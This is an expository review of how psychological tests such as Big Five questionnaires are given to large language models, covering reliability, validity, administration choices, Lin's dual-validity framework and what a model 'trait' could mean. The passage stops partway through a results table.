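# Psychometric Measurement of Large Language Models: Why and How Psychological Tests Are Given to AI Systems

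## What a psychological test is and how a language model takes one

Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological attributes such as personality, values and intelligence. Its tests include questionnaires about habits and attitudes, surveys of values, and puzzles with right and wrong answers. Psychologists developed these tests for people over about a century, and schools, employers and clinics use the scores to describe people and predict what they will do. Researchers have recently begun giving the same tests to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and treating the scores as measurements of the model.

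The systematic review *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave this practice its name. It uses "personality" to mean a regular pattern in a model's responses, without positing any experience behind that pattern. Judging whether a model's score means what it would mean for a person is difficult and requires some knowledge of both the test and the model.

### Constructs, items and error

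Extraversion is a *construct*, an attribute that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from answers or behaviour, such as talking a lot, seeking company and agreeing with the statement "I am the life of the party". A test consists of *items*, which are single questions or statements. The answer to each item is a small sample of behaviour that stands in for all the behaviour the tester never sees.

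Psychological tests come in two broad kinds. A personality test measures what a person tends to do or prefer. It has no correct answers, and a high score on extraversion is no better than a low one. An ability test, such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, measures how well a person can perform, so a higher score is better. The difference matters more when a language model takes the test. A tester can check the model's arithmetic against an answer key, but there is no key for "I am the life of the party", and it is not obvious what fact would make the answer true for a system that has never been to a party.

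Most personality questionnaires use a Likert scale, a graded set of answers that usually runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They are most often based on the Big Five, which describes personality with five traits. The adjectives below follow a 2002 psychology paper by Roccas and colleagues. *Generate labeled training data using Prompt Programming and GPT-3* (2023) used them to tell a language model what kind of person to imitate.

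| Trait | High end | Low end |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | intellectual, imaginative, open-minded | down-to-earth, conventional |
| Conscientiousness | careful, thorough, organized | irresponsible, disorganized |
| Extraversion | sociable, talkative, assertive | retiring, reserved, cautious |
| Agreeableness | good-natured, modest, cooperative | irritable, ruthless, suspicious |
| Neuroticism | anxious, angry, insecure | calm, poised, emotionally stable |

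The instruments differ mainly in length. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys the ones that researchers have given to models. The Big Five Inventory has 44 short statements, and the IPIP-NEO has 300 in its original form and 120 in a popular shorter one. HEXACO, a rival model, adds a sixth dimension called honesty-humility, and its 60-item version has ten items for each dimension. The Ten Item Personality Inventory has only two items for each Big Five trait, one of them *reverse-keyed*, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma, 2024) uses these pairs to roughly estimate how consistently a respondent answers, by reversing the score on the reverse-keyed item and measuring how far it is from the score on the other.

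Why ask ten questions about one trait instead of one? Classical test theory gives the reason in a single line:

$$X = T + E$$

A respondent's observed score $X$ is the sum of a true score $T$ and an error $E$. The true score is the average the respondent would get over endless repetitions of the test, and the error varies from one occasion to the next. If the errors on $k$ items are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of the items has an error variance of only $\sigma^2/k$. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, $\mathrm{Var}(T)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$. Researchers estimate it by repeating the test, by comparing two versions of it, or by checking whether items on the same trait rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha, which usually falls between 0 and 1, summarises that last check.

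A test can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. If a respondent agrees a little too readily on every occasion, the formula counts that habit in $T$, not $E$, so repeating the test will not reveal it. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation and use of a score, and it requires different evidence from reliability. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) examined three kinds. Two tests of extraversion should agree with each other (convergent validity). A test of extraversion should correlate much less strongly with a test of agreeableness (discriminant validity). Scores should also relate to outside criteria, such as measures of mood or creativity, in the way theory predicts (criterion validity).

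Factor analysis looks for structure in the answers, starting from the correlations between items. If people who agree that they are talkative also tend to agree that they are outgoing, and to disagree that they are reserved, one underlying factor can account for all three correlations. Each item's *loading* is the strength and direction of its relationship to that factor. (A later section sets out the formal model.) The method needs many respondents who differ from one another, and a language model appears to be only one. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore simulated many respondents with one model by attaching 1,250 combinations of short biographies and instruction wordings to the same test. This makes factor analysis possible, but the variation it analyses comes from the researchers' prompts.

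### The test-taker

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From everything that stands before, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary,

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the next token and $x_{<t}$ the preceding text. The software picks one token, appends it, and repeats the step. An answer of "4" to a questionnaire item is one such pick.

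*Temperature* controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. At higher settings it draws at random, with probabilities proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the model's probability for a token and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to the answer "4", 0.3 to "5" and 0.1 to "3". At temperature 0 it answers 4 every time. At temperature 1 it answers 5 in about three runs out of ten, and the long-run average is 4.2. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The model is the same in all three cases, so a study that omits its temperature setting describes its measuring procedure incompletely.

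Language models are trained in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of books, articles and websites. This collection may well include the questionnaires themselves and pages explaining how to score them, a problem known as data contamination. In post-training, the developer adapts the model to follow instructions and behave as intended, often using human ratings of its replies. Most studies test models that have been through both phases, because those are the ones the public uses. Their answers to a personality item therefore reflect the developer's choices about tone and conduct as well as patterns in human text.

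Developers and testers can place a standing instruction, called a *system prompt*, before the user's message. The model has no access to earlier exchanges unless the software includes them again in each new request.

### One administration, step by step

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) report one of the more fully documented procedures in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. In April 2026 they gave nine models seven questionnaires, with 157 items in total, in Chinese and in English. Other studies differ at almost every step.

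Serapio-García and colleagues divide a test prompt into a preamble, the item (a statement to rate) and a postamble. The preamble tells the model to answer in keeping with a short biography, such as that of a shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli, and then introduces the item. The postamble lists the permitted answers, sometimes as numbers from 1 to 5 and sometimes as letters from A to E. Plainer prompts omit the biography. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), the model must rate how well each item describes "your personality" and reply with one of five exact phrases. Every item begins with "I see myself as someone who".

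The system prompt can change the test more than any of this wording. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) leaves it empty. Shao and colleagues fill it with a protocol that includes a rule for how an AI system should apply a human-centred statement to itself. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) uses it to give the model a persona, made up of twenty Big Five statements and one person's ratings of them, and the model then has to answer a different scale as that person would. Scores from an empty prompt describe the assistant's default behaviour, while scores from a persona prompt describe how well the model imitates someone, so the two are not comparable even when the items are identical.

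A person fills in a questionnaire from top to bottom and remembers the earlier answers. A tester can reproduce this by sending a model all the items together, so that each answer becomes part of the text that conditions the next. The model may then keep its answers consistent because the earlier ones are in its input. Most of the studies here instead send each item in a fresh request. Serapio-García and colleagues did this so that the content of one item could not influence the answer to another, and Shao and colleagues supplied no history between items or between runs. With separate requests, any consistency among the answers has to come from the model's own regularities. This choice can change the findings. *Who is GPT-3?* (Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg, 2022) found that GPT-3's value scores resembled those of people only when the model had a memory of its earlier responses.

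**Repeated runs.** Because sampling is random, a single run of the test reveals little about how much the answers vary. Shao and colleagues ran the battery five times per model and language, at each provider's default temperature, for a total of 90 complete administrations and 14,130 planned requests. Miotto and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and collected 100 responses per item at every setting above zero. A hundred runs are not equivalent to a hundred participants, because the runs vary far less than people do. The standard deviation of GPT-3's extraversion score was 0.06 at temperature 0.1 and 0.21 at temperature 1.0, compared with about 0.6 in the human samples.

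Models sometimes decline an item or give a reply that fits none of the options. Shao and colleagues resubmitted such items up to four more times and kept the first valid answer, so a model that refused four times and then gave a number counts as having answered. Even so, 13.3% of items stayed unanswered, ranging from 1.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Shao and colleagues averaged the remaining answers within each dimension. On one extraversion scale more than a third of the answers were missing, so some of those averages rest on few items and have more error.

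The simplest way to record a model's answer is to take the number or phrase it writes. *MindShift* (2025) does this, partly because the companies behind closed models often make token probabilities hard to obtain. It sets the temperature to 0 and limits the model to three tokens. Where token probabilities are available, a tester can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted options. Serapio-García and colleagues ranked the options this way and treated the top one as the model's choice. Comparing probabilities always yields an answer, which is convenient but also a weakness, because a model that would have refused in conversation still gets a score.

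**Computing the score.** Suppose a model answers four extraversion items from the Big Five Inventory with 4, 5, 2 and 1 on a five-point scale. The last two items are reverse-keyed, so the tester replaces each of those two answers $x$ with $6 - x$.

| "I see myself as someone who…" | Answer | Keying | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| is talkative | 4 | normal | 4 |
| is outgoing, sociable | 5 | normal | 5 |
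| is reserved | 2 | reversed | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| tends to be quiet | 1 | reversed | 6 − 1 = 5 |

The extraversion score is the mean, (4 + 5 + 4 + 5) / 4 = 4.5. Without the flip, the mean would be 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a strongly extraverted set of answers would look neutral. Reverse-keying also offers some protection against a respondent who agrees with everything. Four answers of 4 become 4, 4, 2 and 2, which average 3. *Your LLM, Your Style* also converts scores from every questionnaire to a common range from 0 to 100, where a 4.5 on a five-point scale becomes 87.5.

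A score of 4.5 means little until someone compares it with a distribution of scores. Manuals for human tests provide scores from a large reference sample, called a norm group. Studies of models usually use these human norms, which assumes that the test works the same way for models and people.

### Conversations and simulations

The tests described so far are *structured tests*, with fixed questions and answer options. They are cheap, quick to score and easy to repeat. But people seldom ask a chatbot to rate itself from 1 to 5, and Ye and colleagues describe two formats that are closer to ordinary use.

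In an *open conversation* the model replies freely, and the tester scores the text, which is the difficult part. The prompt may be a request for advice, a moral dilemma taken from an online forum, or an instruction to write a long personal story. Some researchers count words that psychologists associate with a trait, a method that is transparent but misses nuance. Others use trained human raters, and a growing number use another language model to judge the text. In an *agent simulation* the model plays a role in an unfolding scene, such as a negotiation with other models, and the tester scores what it does. These simulations can reveal behaviour that questionnaire items don't cover, but they are hard to standardise or reproduce.

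Changing the format of a test can reverse a model's result. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, gave nine models the Big Five Inventory and a set of vignettes, short descriptions of everyday situations that the model responds to in its own words. Mixtral-8x7b scored 2 for extraversion on the questionnaire and 5 on the vignettes. Two other language models, GPT-4 and Llama3-70b, rated the vignette answers and agreed closely (a weighted kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between two similar judges does not show that either is right, and the vignette score rests on very little text, since only five vignettes cover the five traits. But a three-point gap on a five-point scale is hard to explain by noise alone, and it is an early sign that the two formats may not measure the same thing.

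### From geometric analogies to GPT-3

People have proposed giving psychological tests to machines for almost as long as artificial intelligence has existed, starting with tests of ability. In 1964 Thomas Evans described a program that solved geometric analogy problems like those in intelligence tests, where the task is to choose the figure that relates to C as B relates to A. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of the field, proposed building a single program that could take a whole standard intelligence test. Neither led to a lasting research programme. Evans's program could only solve analogies, so critics could fairly object that it showed little about intelligence in general.

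Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, tried to answer that objection by including a wider range of tests. They proposed that AI is, or should largely be, "psychometric AI," the attempt to build systems that perform well on all established tests of mental ability, including tests of artistic and literary creativity and of mechanical skill. Their example was PERI, a laboratory robot that solved block-design puzzles and assembled the solution with its gripper. They treated the tests as goals for engineers, with success meaning a high score, and were not interested in PERI's personality traits, such as agreeableness.

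That question arose once models could respond to almost any sentence. Miotto and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the 60 HEXACO items and a 21-item values survey, and presented the results as the first evidence from a psychological assessment of the model. Their claim to be first is disputable, because Romero and colleagues quote a similar one from the creators of the Machine Personality Inventory, who gave Big Five items to GPT-3 and several smaller models. Romero and colleagues also describe another early project, which ran a text classifier over the output of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to estimate their traits.

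GPT-3's average scores looked unremarkable. It scored 3.51 on extraversion, compared with 3.47 for male college students and 3.49 for female ones. It also reported an age and a gender when asked, but unlike a person's, these changed with temperature, a sampling setting the tester chooses. At temperature 0, it reported being a 33-year-old woman. At temperature 1, the average reported age was below 26, and two in five gender answers were something other than female.

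The correlations between traits were even odder. In the human samples, people who scored higher on honesty-humility also tended to score somewhat higher on agreeableness, with correlations of about 0.25. For GPT-3 the correlation was 0.01. This is probably largely because Miotto and colleagues asked every item in a separate request, so answers to different items could not be matched to a single respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues still rightly concluded from the uneven pattern that an ordinary-looking average is weak evidence of a trait, and that a questionnaire given to a model needs formal checks of reliability and validity before anyone relies on its scores.

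## Reasons for testing language models this way

Researchers who give language models psychological tests rely on three assumptions, usually without stating them. The first is that models show stable patterns of behaviour that ordinary AI tests miss. The second is that psychologists have good methods for measuring such patterns. The third is that the scores help someone make a decision, such as whether to release a model or which chatbot to use in a classroom.

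There is some evidence that models have patterns worth measuring. In the studies that Ye and colleagues review, the more advanced chat models usually score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, and models of different generations have different profiles. Maths problems would not reveal such patterns. Two models can solve the same share of problems even if only one of them gives way when a user insists on a wrong answer. Researchers disagree about how stable the patterns are. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, cites work in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores held steady for about four months, although prompts that assigned the model a character shifted them. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that the profiles result largely from how models are measured.

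Testers can borrow psychology's questionnaires, its procedures for checking whether a questionnaire measures what it should, or both. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends only the procedures. Psychologists study abstract attributes with noisy survey questions, so they had to develop formal models for testing their measures, and people who evaluate AI have much the same problem. *The Ethics Engine* (2025) goes further and defends giving models the human questionnaires themselves. It cites research reporting that models trained on human data reproduce human answers and form internal representations that partly correspond to human neural ones. It argues that if models handle the meaning of words as people do, tests made of words should work on both.

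A partial correspondence is weak support for testing models this way, because a model and a person may process the sentence "I worry about the future" in similar ways and the sentence may still be true of only one of them. Lin points out that anxiety in people presupposes experience of time, a persistent self and a body that threats can harm. Nobody has established that current models have these. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) adds that self-report questionnaires presuppose a respondent with agency, whereas a model's answers reflect many characters in its training data. These objections weaken the case for the questionnaires more than the case for the checking procedures, which researchers would use to find out that a questionnaire had failed.

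A score can be stable and still be useless for making decisions. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* gives the example of astrological signs. A person's sign never changes, but it shows no consistent effect on behaviour, so knowing it doesn't help an employer predict how that person will behave.

### Psychometric tests and benchmarks

Most AI testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school maths word problems, and a model's score is the share of its final answers that exactly match the answer key. Ye and colleagues argue that benchmark scores and psychological test scores stand for different things, although both are averages over many items.

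| | Psychometric test | Typical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | measure a construct | rank models on a task |
| Items | often few, each one checked | many, often taken from existing datasets |
| Test-takers | a large sample | one model is enough |
| Result | estimate of an underlying attribute | average accuracy |
| Main concern | evidence of validity | breadth and difficulty |

These differences reflect two theories of measurement. A personality psychologist typically assumes that a person's conscientiousness causes their answers to all the conscientiousness items, so each good item reflects the same trait and a few are enough. People who build benchmarks tend to assume that the tasks together represent the ability, so they keep adding items to cover as much of it as possible. This makes the average score very repeatable, but it doesn't correct a skewed selection of tasks. *Measuring what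 Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it handles large numbers, and adding a thousand similar questions would not help.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% presented evidence of validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws on the same review and argues that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless. That seems too harsh, because a benchmark built from real programming jobs can help a software firm choose a model even if nobody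 has shown that it measures "coding ability" in general. The missing evidence becomes a problem when someone reports the score as a measure of reasoning or safety.

The contrast is also narrowing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks 56 benchmarks, including some meant to measure safety, for convergent and discriminant validity. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates tasks by the demands they make, builds ability profiles for 15 models, and uses the ratings and profiles to predict results on new tasks.

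Many studies that use psychological tests leave out the psychometrics. Ye and colleagues say that just giving a model a scale and reporting the score has limited scientific value, and they cite a review which found that 25 studies often overlooked basic requirements such as reliability and validity. A study that only averages a model's answers to 44 statements uses the same method as a benchmark study, even if the statements come from a personality test.

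### Four purposes for one score

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises benchmark authors to state what a score is supposed to mean and what decision it will inform before they interpret it, and the same advice applies to personality scores. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, also warn against confusing three kinds of research: using a model to assess people, using it to simulate people, and assessing the model itself. Aside from assessing people, researchers mainly want scores so that they can forecast how a model will behave in deployment, check that it acts in line with human values, simulate human participants, or protect the model's users.

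Suppose a chatbot scores 4.6 out of 5 on agreeableness, with a standard deviation of 0.1 over repeated runs. A human comparison group averages 3.7, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

A company that wants to put the chatbot on its customer-service line needs a forecast, so it needs predictive validity. Models with higher agreeableness scores must turn out to be more courteous to customers, preferably under the company's own system prompt. One model's score cannot establish this, because a correlation requires several models with different scores. The test must also be reliable. The correlation between a score and any criterion cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so with a test–retest reliability of 0.40 it can reach at most

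$$\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63,$$

even if the company measures courtesy perfectly. If the evidence holds up, the company can use the 4.6 without knowing why the chatbot is courteous.

**Ethical alignment.** Checking alignment also needs predictive validity, but for different behaviour, and someone has to decide which behaviour is right. Suppose a user asks for help pressuring an elderly relative to change a will. Agreeableness includes both kindness, which would mean refusing for the relative's sake, and cooperativeness, which would mean helping the user. A model that scores 4.6 on agreeableness could do either, so a score that was useful to the company may be worthless here.

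Nor can a tester read the direction of the effect off the trait's name. Lin cites simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority orders a participant to give another person electric shocks. One might expect agreeable participants to comply. Models prompted to be highly agreeable instead disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality prompt, and many quit before the victim showed any distress. These were assigned personas, so the result says little about a model whose default answers happen to score high. (Value tests, which address alignment more directly, have their own section.)

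A model used to simulate people has to produce scores that match those of a specified human population in their average, their spread and their relations to other answers. The chatbot matches people poorly, since its score is 1.5 standard deviations above the human mean (around the 93rd percentile if human scores follow a normal distribution) and its answers vary only a sixth as much as people's. Persona prompts might bring it much closer to the human distribution. A survey researcher could then use its answers even if its score did not predict how it behaves with customers.

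Protecting users requires measuring the users themselves. The chatbot's score may be related to how people see it. In research that Lin cites, chatbots' self-reported traits mostly correlated weakly with users' impressions of them, with agreeableness the only consistent exception. But a chatbot that people find pleasant may not be good for them. The score of 4.6 does not show whether a lonely person is better off after a month of conversations, or whether someone with a mistaken belief about their medication comes away more convinced of it. To find out, researchers would have to compare what people believe, decide and feel with and without the chatbot.

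### Lin's dual-validity framework

Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, has proposed a general framework for deciding how much evidence a claim needs. He calls it "dual" because it combines two traditions that psychology has largely kept apart: psychometric validation, which establishes what a score means, and causal inference, which establishes what conclusions a study's design supports, such as whether an experimental change produced the difference in scores.

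A study can have a sound measure but a flawed experimental design, or the reverse. In one study that Lin discusses, the researchers simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and American participants in English. Even with a flawless questionnaire, they could not have told whether the assigned culture or the language of the prompt caused the differences. Testing all four combinations of culture and language would have separated the two effects. Nor can a good experimental design make up for a measure that reacts strongly to labels. In work on moral dilemmas, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences.

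The evidence required then grows with the ambition of the claim. Lin's example is a model that produces the sentence "I am anxious".

| Use of the model | Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Research tool | It can label or write anxious text for a study of people | accuracy against a criterion such as human coders, and robustness to rewording |
| Behavioural characterisation | Its output shows an anxiety-like pattern under stated conditions | reliability and validity of the test |
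| Human simulation | Its answers match those of a particular human population | the evidence for characterisation, plus a match with human data that survives changes of prompt |
| Cognitive modelling | Its processes shed light on human anxiety | the evidence for simulation, plus evidence about internal mechanisms |

Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, turns this into a checklist. The main error it is meant to prevent is supporting a claim from a lower row of the table with evidence that is enough only for a higher one, such as concluding that a model understands other minds because it labels text accurately. The checklist also requires evidence of measurement invariance, which researchers assume when they use human norms, before they compare a model's score directly with a human one.

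Forecasting and alignment belong with behavioural characterisation, where predictive validity counts as part of the evidence. Protecting users has no row of its own, and Lin covers it only partly, under the consequences of using a score. The strict ordering is also open to question. A pollster who wants to reproduce the distribution of survey answers may need only a close match with human data, so it is not obvious why the model should first have to pass a test of its own traits. Lin lists this as unsettled, asking when researchers might use models to emulate human responses without implying that the model has the construct.

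He calls the typical result of skipping these checks a *measurement phantom*, a statistical regularity in a model's output that someone mistakes for a psychological phenomenon. One of his examples is LLaMA2-70B's score on a difficult test of recognising a faux pas, a remark that offends because the speaker doesn't know some relevant fact. The model beat both humans and GPT-4 but did poorly on most other tests of understanding people. It was biased towards saying that the speaker did not know, which was the correct answer on this test. When the researchers added stories implying that the speaker did know, the model did not adjust its answers.

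Lin compares such a result to a clinical thermometer's reading in boiling water. The reading is always the thermometer's maximum, and it gives little information about the water's temperature.

### Whether a pattern of output is enough

Ye and colleagues avoid part of this problem by claiming less. They define a model's personality as a pattern in its responses, extend this definition to every other construct, and call such a pattern a "synthetic behavioral manifestation". Under this definition, researchers can study a model's agreeableness without first settling whether the model has feelings or a self.

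Defining a construct as a pattern in a model's output conflicts with the causal theory of measurement, which treats an attribute as the cause of the answers. One version of the theory, which Lin takes from Borsboom and colleagues, holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists in the test-taker and changes in it produce changes in the score. A pattern in the answers cannot also be their cause, so saying that a chatbot gives agreeable replies because it is agreeable would explain nothing. Ye and colleagues could reasonably reply that something in the trained network produces the pattern and that "agreeableness" is a placeholder for it. But the construct would then be more than a pattern of output, and researchers would need evidence of what produces the pattern.

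The cause of a model's answers matters more for some purposes than for others. It matters little when researchers use a model to simulate people, because they compare one set of answers with another. A company can also predict a model's courtesy from its test score without knowing the cause, just as car insurers predict accidents from past accidents without a theory of each driver's mind. The prediction works only if the pattern in the test extends to real conversations, and a company that doesn't know the cause has little warning of when the pattern will stop holding, for example after a model update or in a much longer conversation.

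The gap is most serious for alignment. Ye and colleagues report studies in which value scores predicted models' scores on safety tests, which is encouraging, but this only links one test to another. The situations that worry people most are rare and often unlike anything the testers tried. A pattern seen in ordinary cases is weak evidence about those situations unless researchers know something about what produces it.

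If the aim is to protect users, a model's patterns of output are the right thing to measure about it, because the output is what reaches people. Measuring these patterns shows what people are exposed to, as measuring lead in drinking water does. Any harm or benefit has to be measured in the people exposed.

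## What a personality trait could mean in a language model

Calling a person shy means that they speak up less than most people, at work as well as at parties, and will probably still do so next year. *Personality testing of large language models* quotes a definition of personality as a "relatively stable, consistent, and enduring internal characteristic" that observers infer from someone's behaviour, attitudes, feelings and habits. This definition assumes an individual who persists from one occasion to the next and is distinct from everyone else. People who test humans never have to defend that assumption, because each respondent has one body and one life.

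Suppose a developer opens two chats with the same model, using a system prompt that tells it to be shy in one and bold in the other. The model scores 1.2 on an extraversion questionnaire in the shy chat and 4.8 in the bold one. Both scores may be repeatable, but it is unclear what they measure.

### What takes the place of the person

The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that stay fixed during use, are the obvious place to look for a trait, because they last and differ from one model to another. But they are identical in the two chats, so if the weights are the respondent, the same respondent scored 1.2 and 4.8 in the same minute. People vary too, and someone may be quiet at a funeral and loud at a wedding, but a psychologist can average over the situations in that person's life. Nobody has a comparable list of prompts to average over, and a tester who happened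 to collect mostly prompts that elicit shy behaviour would conclude that the model is shy. The weights contain something closer to a rule that links prompts to behaviour, and the behaviour it produces can cover nearly the whole scale.

A tester can instead treat the respondent as the model with its default instructions, meaning the weights plus whatever system prompt the developer normally supplies. The shy and bold chats are then weak evidence of the model's own extraversion, because the model was told how to act in both. The tester opens a third chat without either instruction and scores that one. This is the natural choice for a company comparing products or a regulator inspecting them. Its weakness is that the developer sets the default for business reasons and can change it at any time. The same weights may also run under one system prompt in an app and another in a customer-service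 tool.

If the persona is the respondent, the two chats contain two respondents, so their scores don't contradict each other. Either persona can appear again in a later conversation. A tester hardly needs a questionnaire to learn that the shy persona is shy, since the developer wrote that into the prompt. The questionnaire is more useful for finding out which other traits come with the shyness.

Treating each conversation as a respondent also gives two respondents, but a conversation may be over in five minutes, so nothing in it can endure the way human personality does. The user could also tell the model to be bold halfway through the shy chat. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses this possibility while asking where a model's mind would be located if it had one. On its "instance-persona view", a conversation that changes character contains two minds, one before the change and one after.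 On its "model-persona view", the mind is the set of mechanisms in the model that produce a given persona, wherever that persona appears. The paper treats both views as serious options and does not choose between them.

This uncertainty also affects the test items, because many of them are about "I". Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, list several things a chatbot's "I" might refer to: the servers it runs on, the process serving all current users, the single instance in this chat, or a saved state that someone could restore later. When they asked ChatGPT, it answered that the word could mean either this instance or ChatGPT as a whole.

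Researchers can leave the philosophical question open, but before collecting data they have to choose what each row of the dataset represents. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, gave 300 items to 25 models, which allows comparisons between models (a later section covers the failure of prediction). Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, also ask whether Big Five tests capture differences across models. Other studies draw all their rows from one model under different prompts. A correlation found across prompts need not hold across models, just as a correlation across one person's moods need not hold across people.

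### Cause, disposition or role

Even with the unit fixed, researchers mean different things when they say that it has a trait. (Some critics call any such statement an ontological error, a charge that belongs with the comparison of models and people.)

In the reading closest to psychology, a trait is something inside the respondent that causes its questionnaire answers and much of its other behaviour. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) starts from a cautious version of this idea. It suggests that training text contains traces of its writers' personalities and values, that models acquire traits from this text "metaphorically speaking", and that those traits may influence what the models do in applications. This reading is appealing because a known cause would justify predictions about untested situations, which a pattern of output alone does not.

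A cause located in the weights alone cannot explain why the two chats differ, because they share the same weights. Defenders of the inner-cause reading can instead locate the cause in the state that the network enters after processing the prompt, but that state lasts only as long as the prompt remains in the input. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* rejects the inner-cause reading on the grounds that models have no consciousness, autobiographical memory or internal states and show at most "personality expression". The claim about internal states is too strong, because a network computes many internal values to produce each token, and researchers can read and change them. Experiments are needed to determine whether any of these values work like a trait.

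**Dispositions.** A trait could be a disposition, which is a fact about how a model would reply under stated conditions. Solubility is a disposition too, since salt in a dry jar is soluble because of what it would do in water. This view extends the output pattern that Ye and colleagues describe to occasions nobody has yet observed, and it requires no theory of the network. It also fits the two chats, since the model is disposed to give reserved replies when told to be shy and forward ones when told to be bold, and it may have some other tendency when told nothing.

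A capable model will show nearly every trait under some prompt, so saying that it "has the disposition" to be cruel, timid or pedantic conveys very little unless someone fixes the conditions in advance. "Scores high on agreeableness" would have to become something like "gives agreeable answers in English, under an empty system prompt, in the first reply", just as a chemist reports solubility at a given temperature.

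Shanahan and colleagues propose that a chatbot's apparent beliefs and character belong to a role that the system is playing. In their account, a developer turns a base model, which has only been pre-trained, into a chatbot by starting the conversation with a hidden text that describes a character and gives some sample dialogue. The model then produces the most plausible continuation of the text, which is what such a character would say. The user's messages extend or overwrite the description, so the role may become one the developer never intended, such as the rejected lover or the rogue AI, both familiar figures in the training text.

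Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot is more like an improvising actor than one who knows the part before going on stage, and they illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot asked to "think of" an object generally picks nothing. It produces answers that fit the earlier ones, and at the end it names an object that fits them all. If the user has the software regenerate the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. Personality may work the same way. The conversation so far is compatible with many characters, and the model's next answer rules some of them out, so the model need not have a settled character when it answers the first item of a questionnaire.

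This reading explains the two chats most simply, as one system playing two parts, only one of which is shy. It also removes the reason to look for a real personality underneath. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a base model has no authentic voice and that it is "role-play all the way down". They think the behaviour can still do harm, since a user who sends money to a model playing a swindler loses that money.

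Shanahan and colleagues' argument is weakest for the models that people use most. They limit it to base models, and say that the effect of further training is unclear and that the distinction between the system and its characters may start to break down. Post-training rewards one character, the helpful assistant, over an enormous number of examples. If a model returns to that character whenever it isn't instructed to play another, that tendency is hard to distinguish from a trait.

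### Eighteen models and 1,250 personas

Serapio-García and colleagues used the persona as the unit of analysis. Their study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, but the figures here come from the preprint. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, the most recent being GPT-4o from 2024. To simulate 1,250 respondents, they combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of wording the answer scale. Each respondent took the long IPIP-NEO, the Big Five Inventory and 11 scales for related attributes such as aggression and creativity, for a total of 523,750 answers per model.

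They required three indices of reliability to reach 0.70, one of them Cronbach's alpha. When all $k$ items of a scale have equal variance and an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}.$$

The IPIP-NEO has 60 items per trait, so an average correlation of only 0.10 between items gives an alpha of 0.87, and an average of 0.35 gives 0.97. A high alpha on this test therefore requires only weak correlations between items. These correlations are calculated across the rows of the dataset. In human studies each row is a person, but here each row is a prompt, so a high alpha shows that a prompt that raises the model's answer to one extraversion item tends to raise its answers to the others.

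Convergent validity required the two inventories' scores for the same trait to correlate at 0.60 or more on average. Discriminant validity required that correlation to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Seven of the models show the range of results.

| Model | Training | Alpha, lowest to highest trait | Same trait on both tests | Margin over different traits |
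|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | base | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B | base | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
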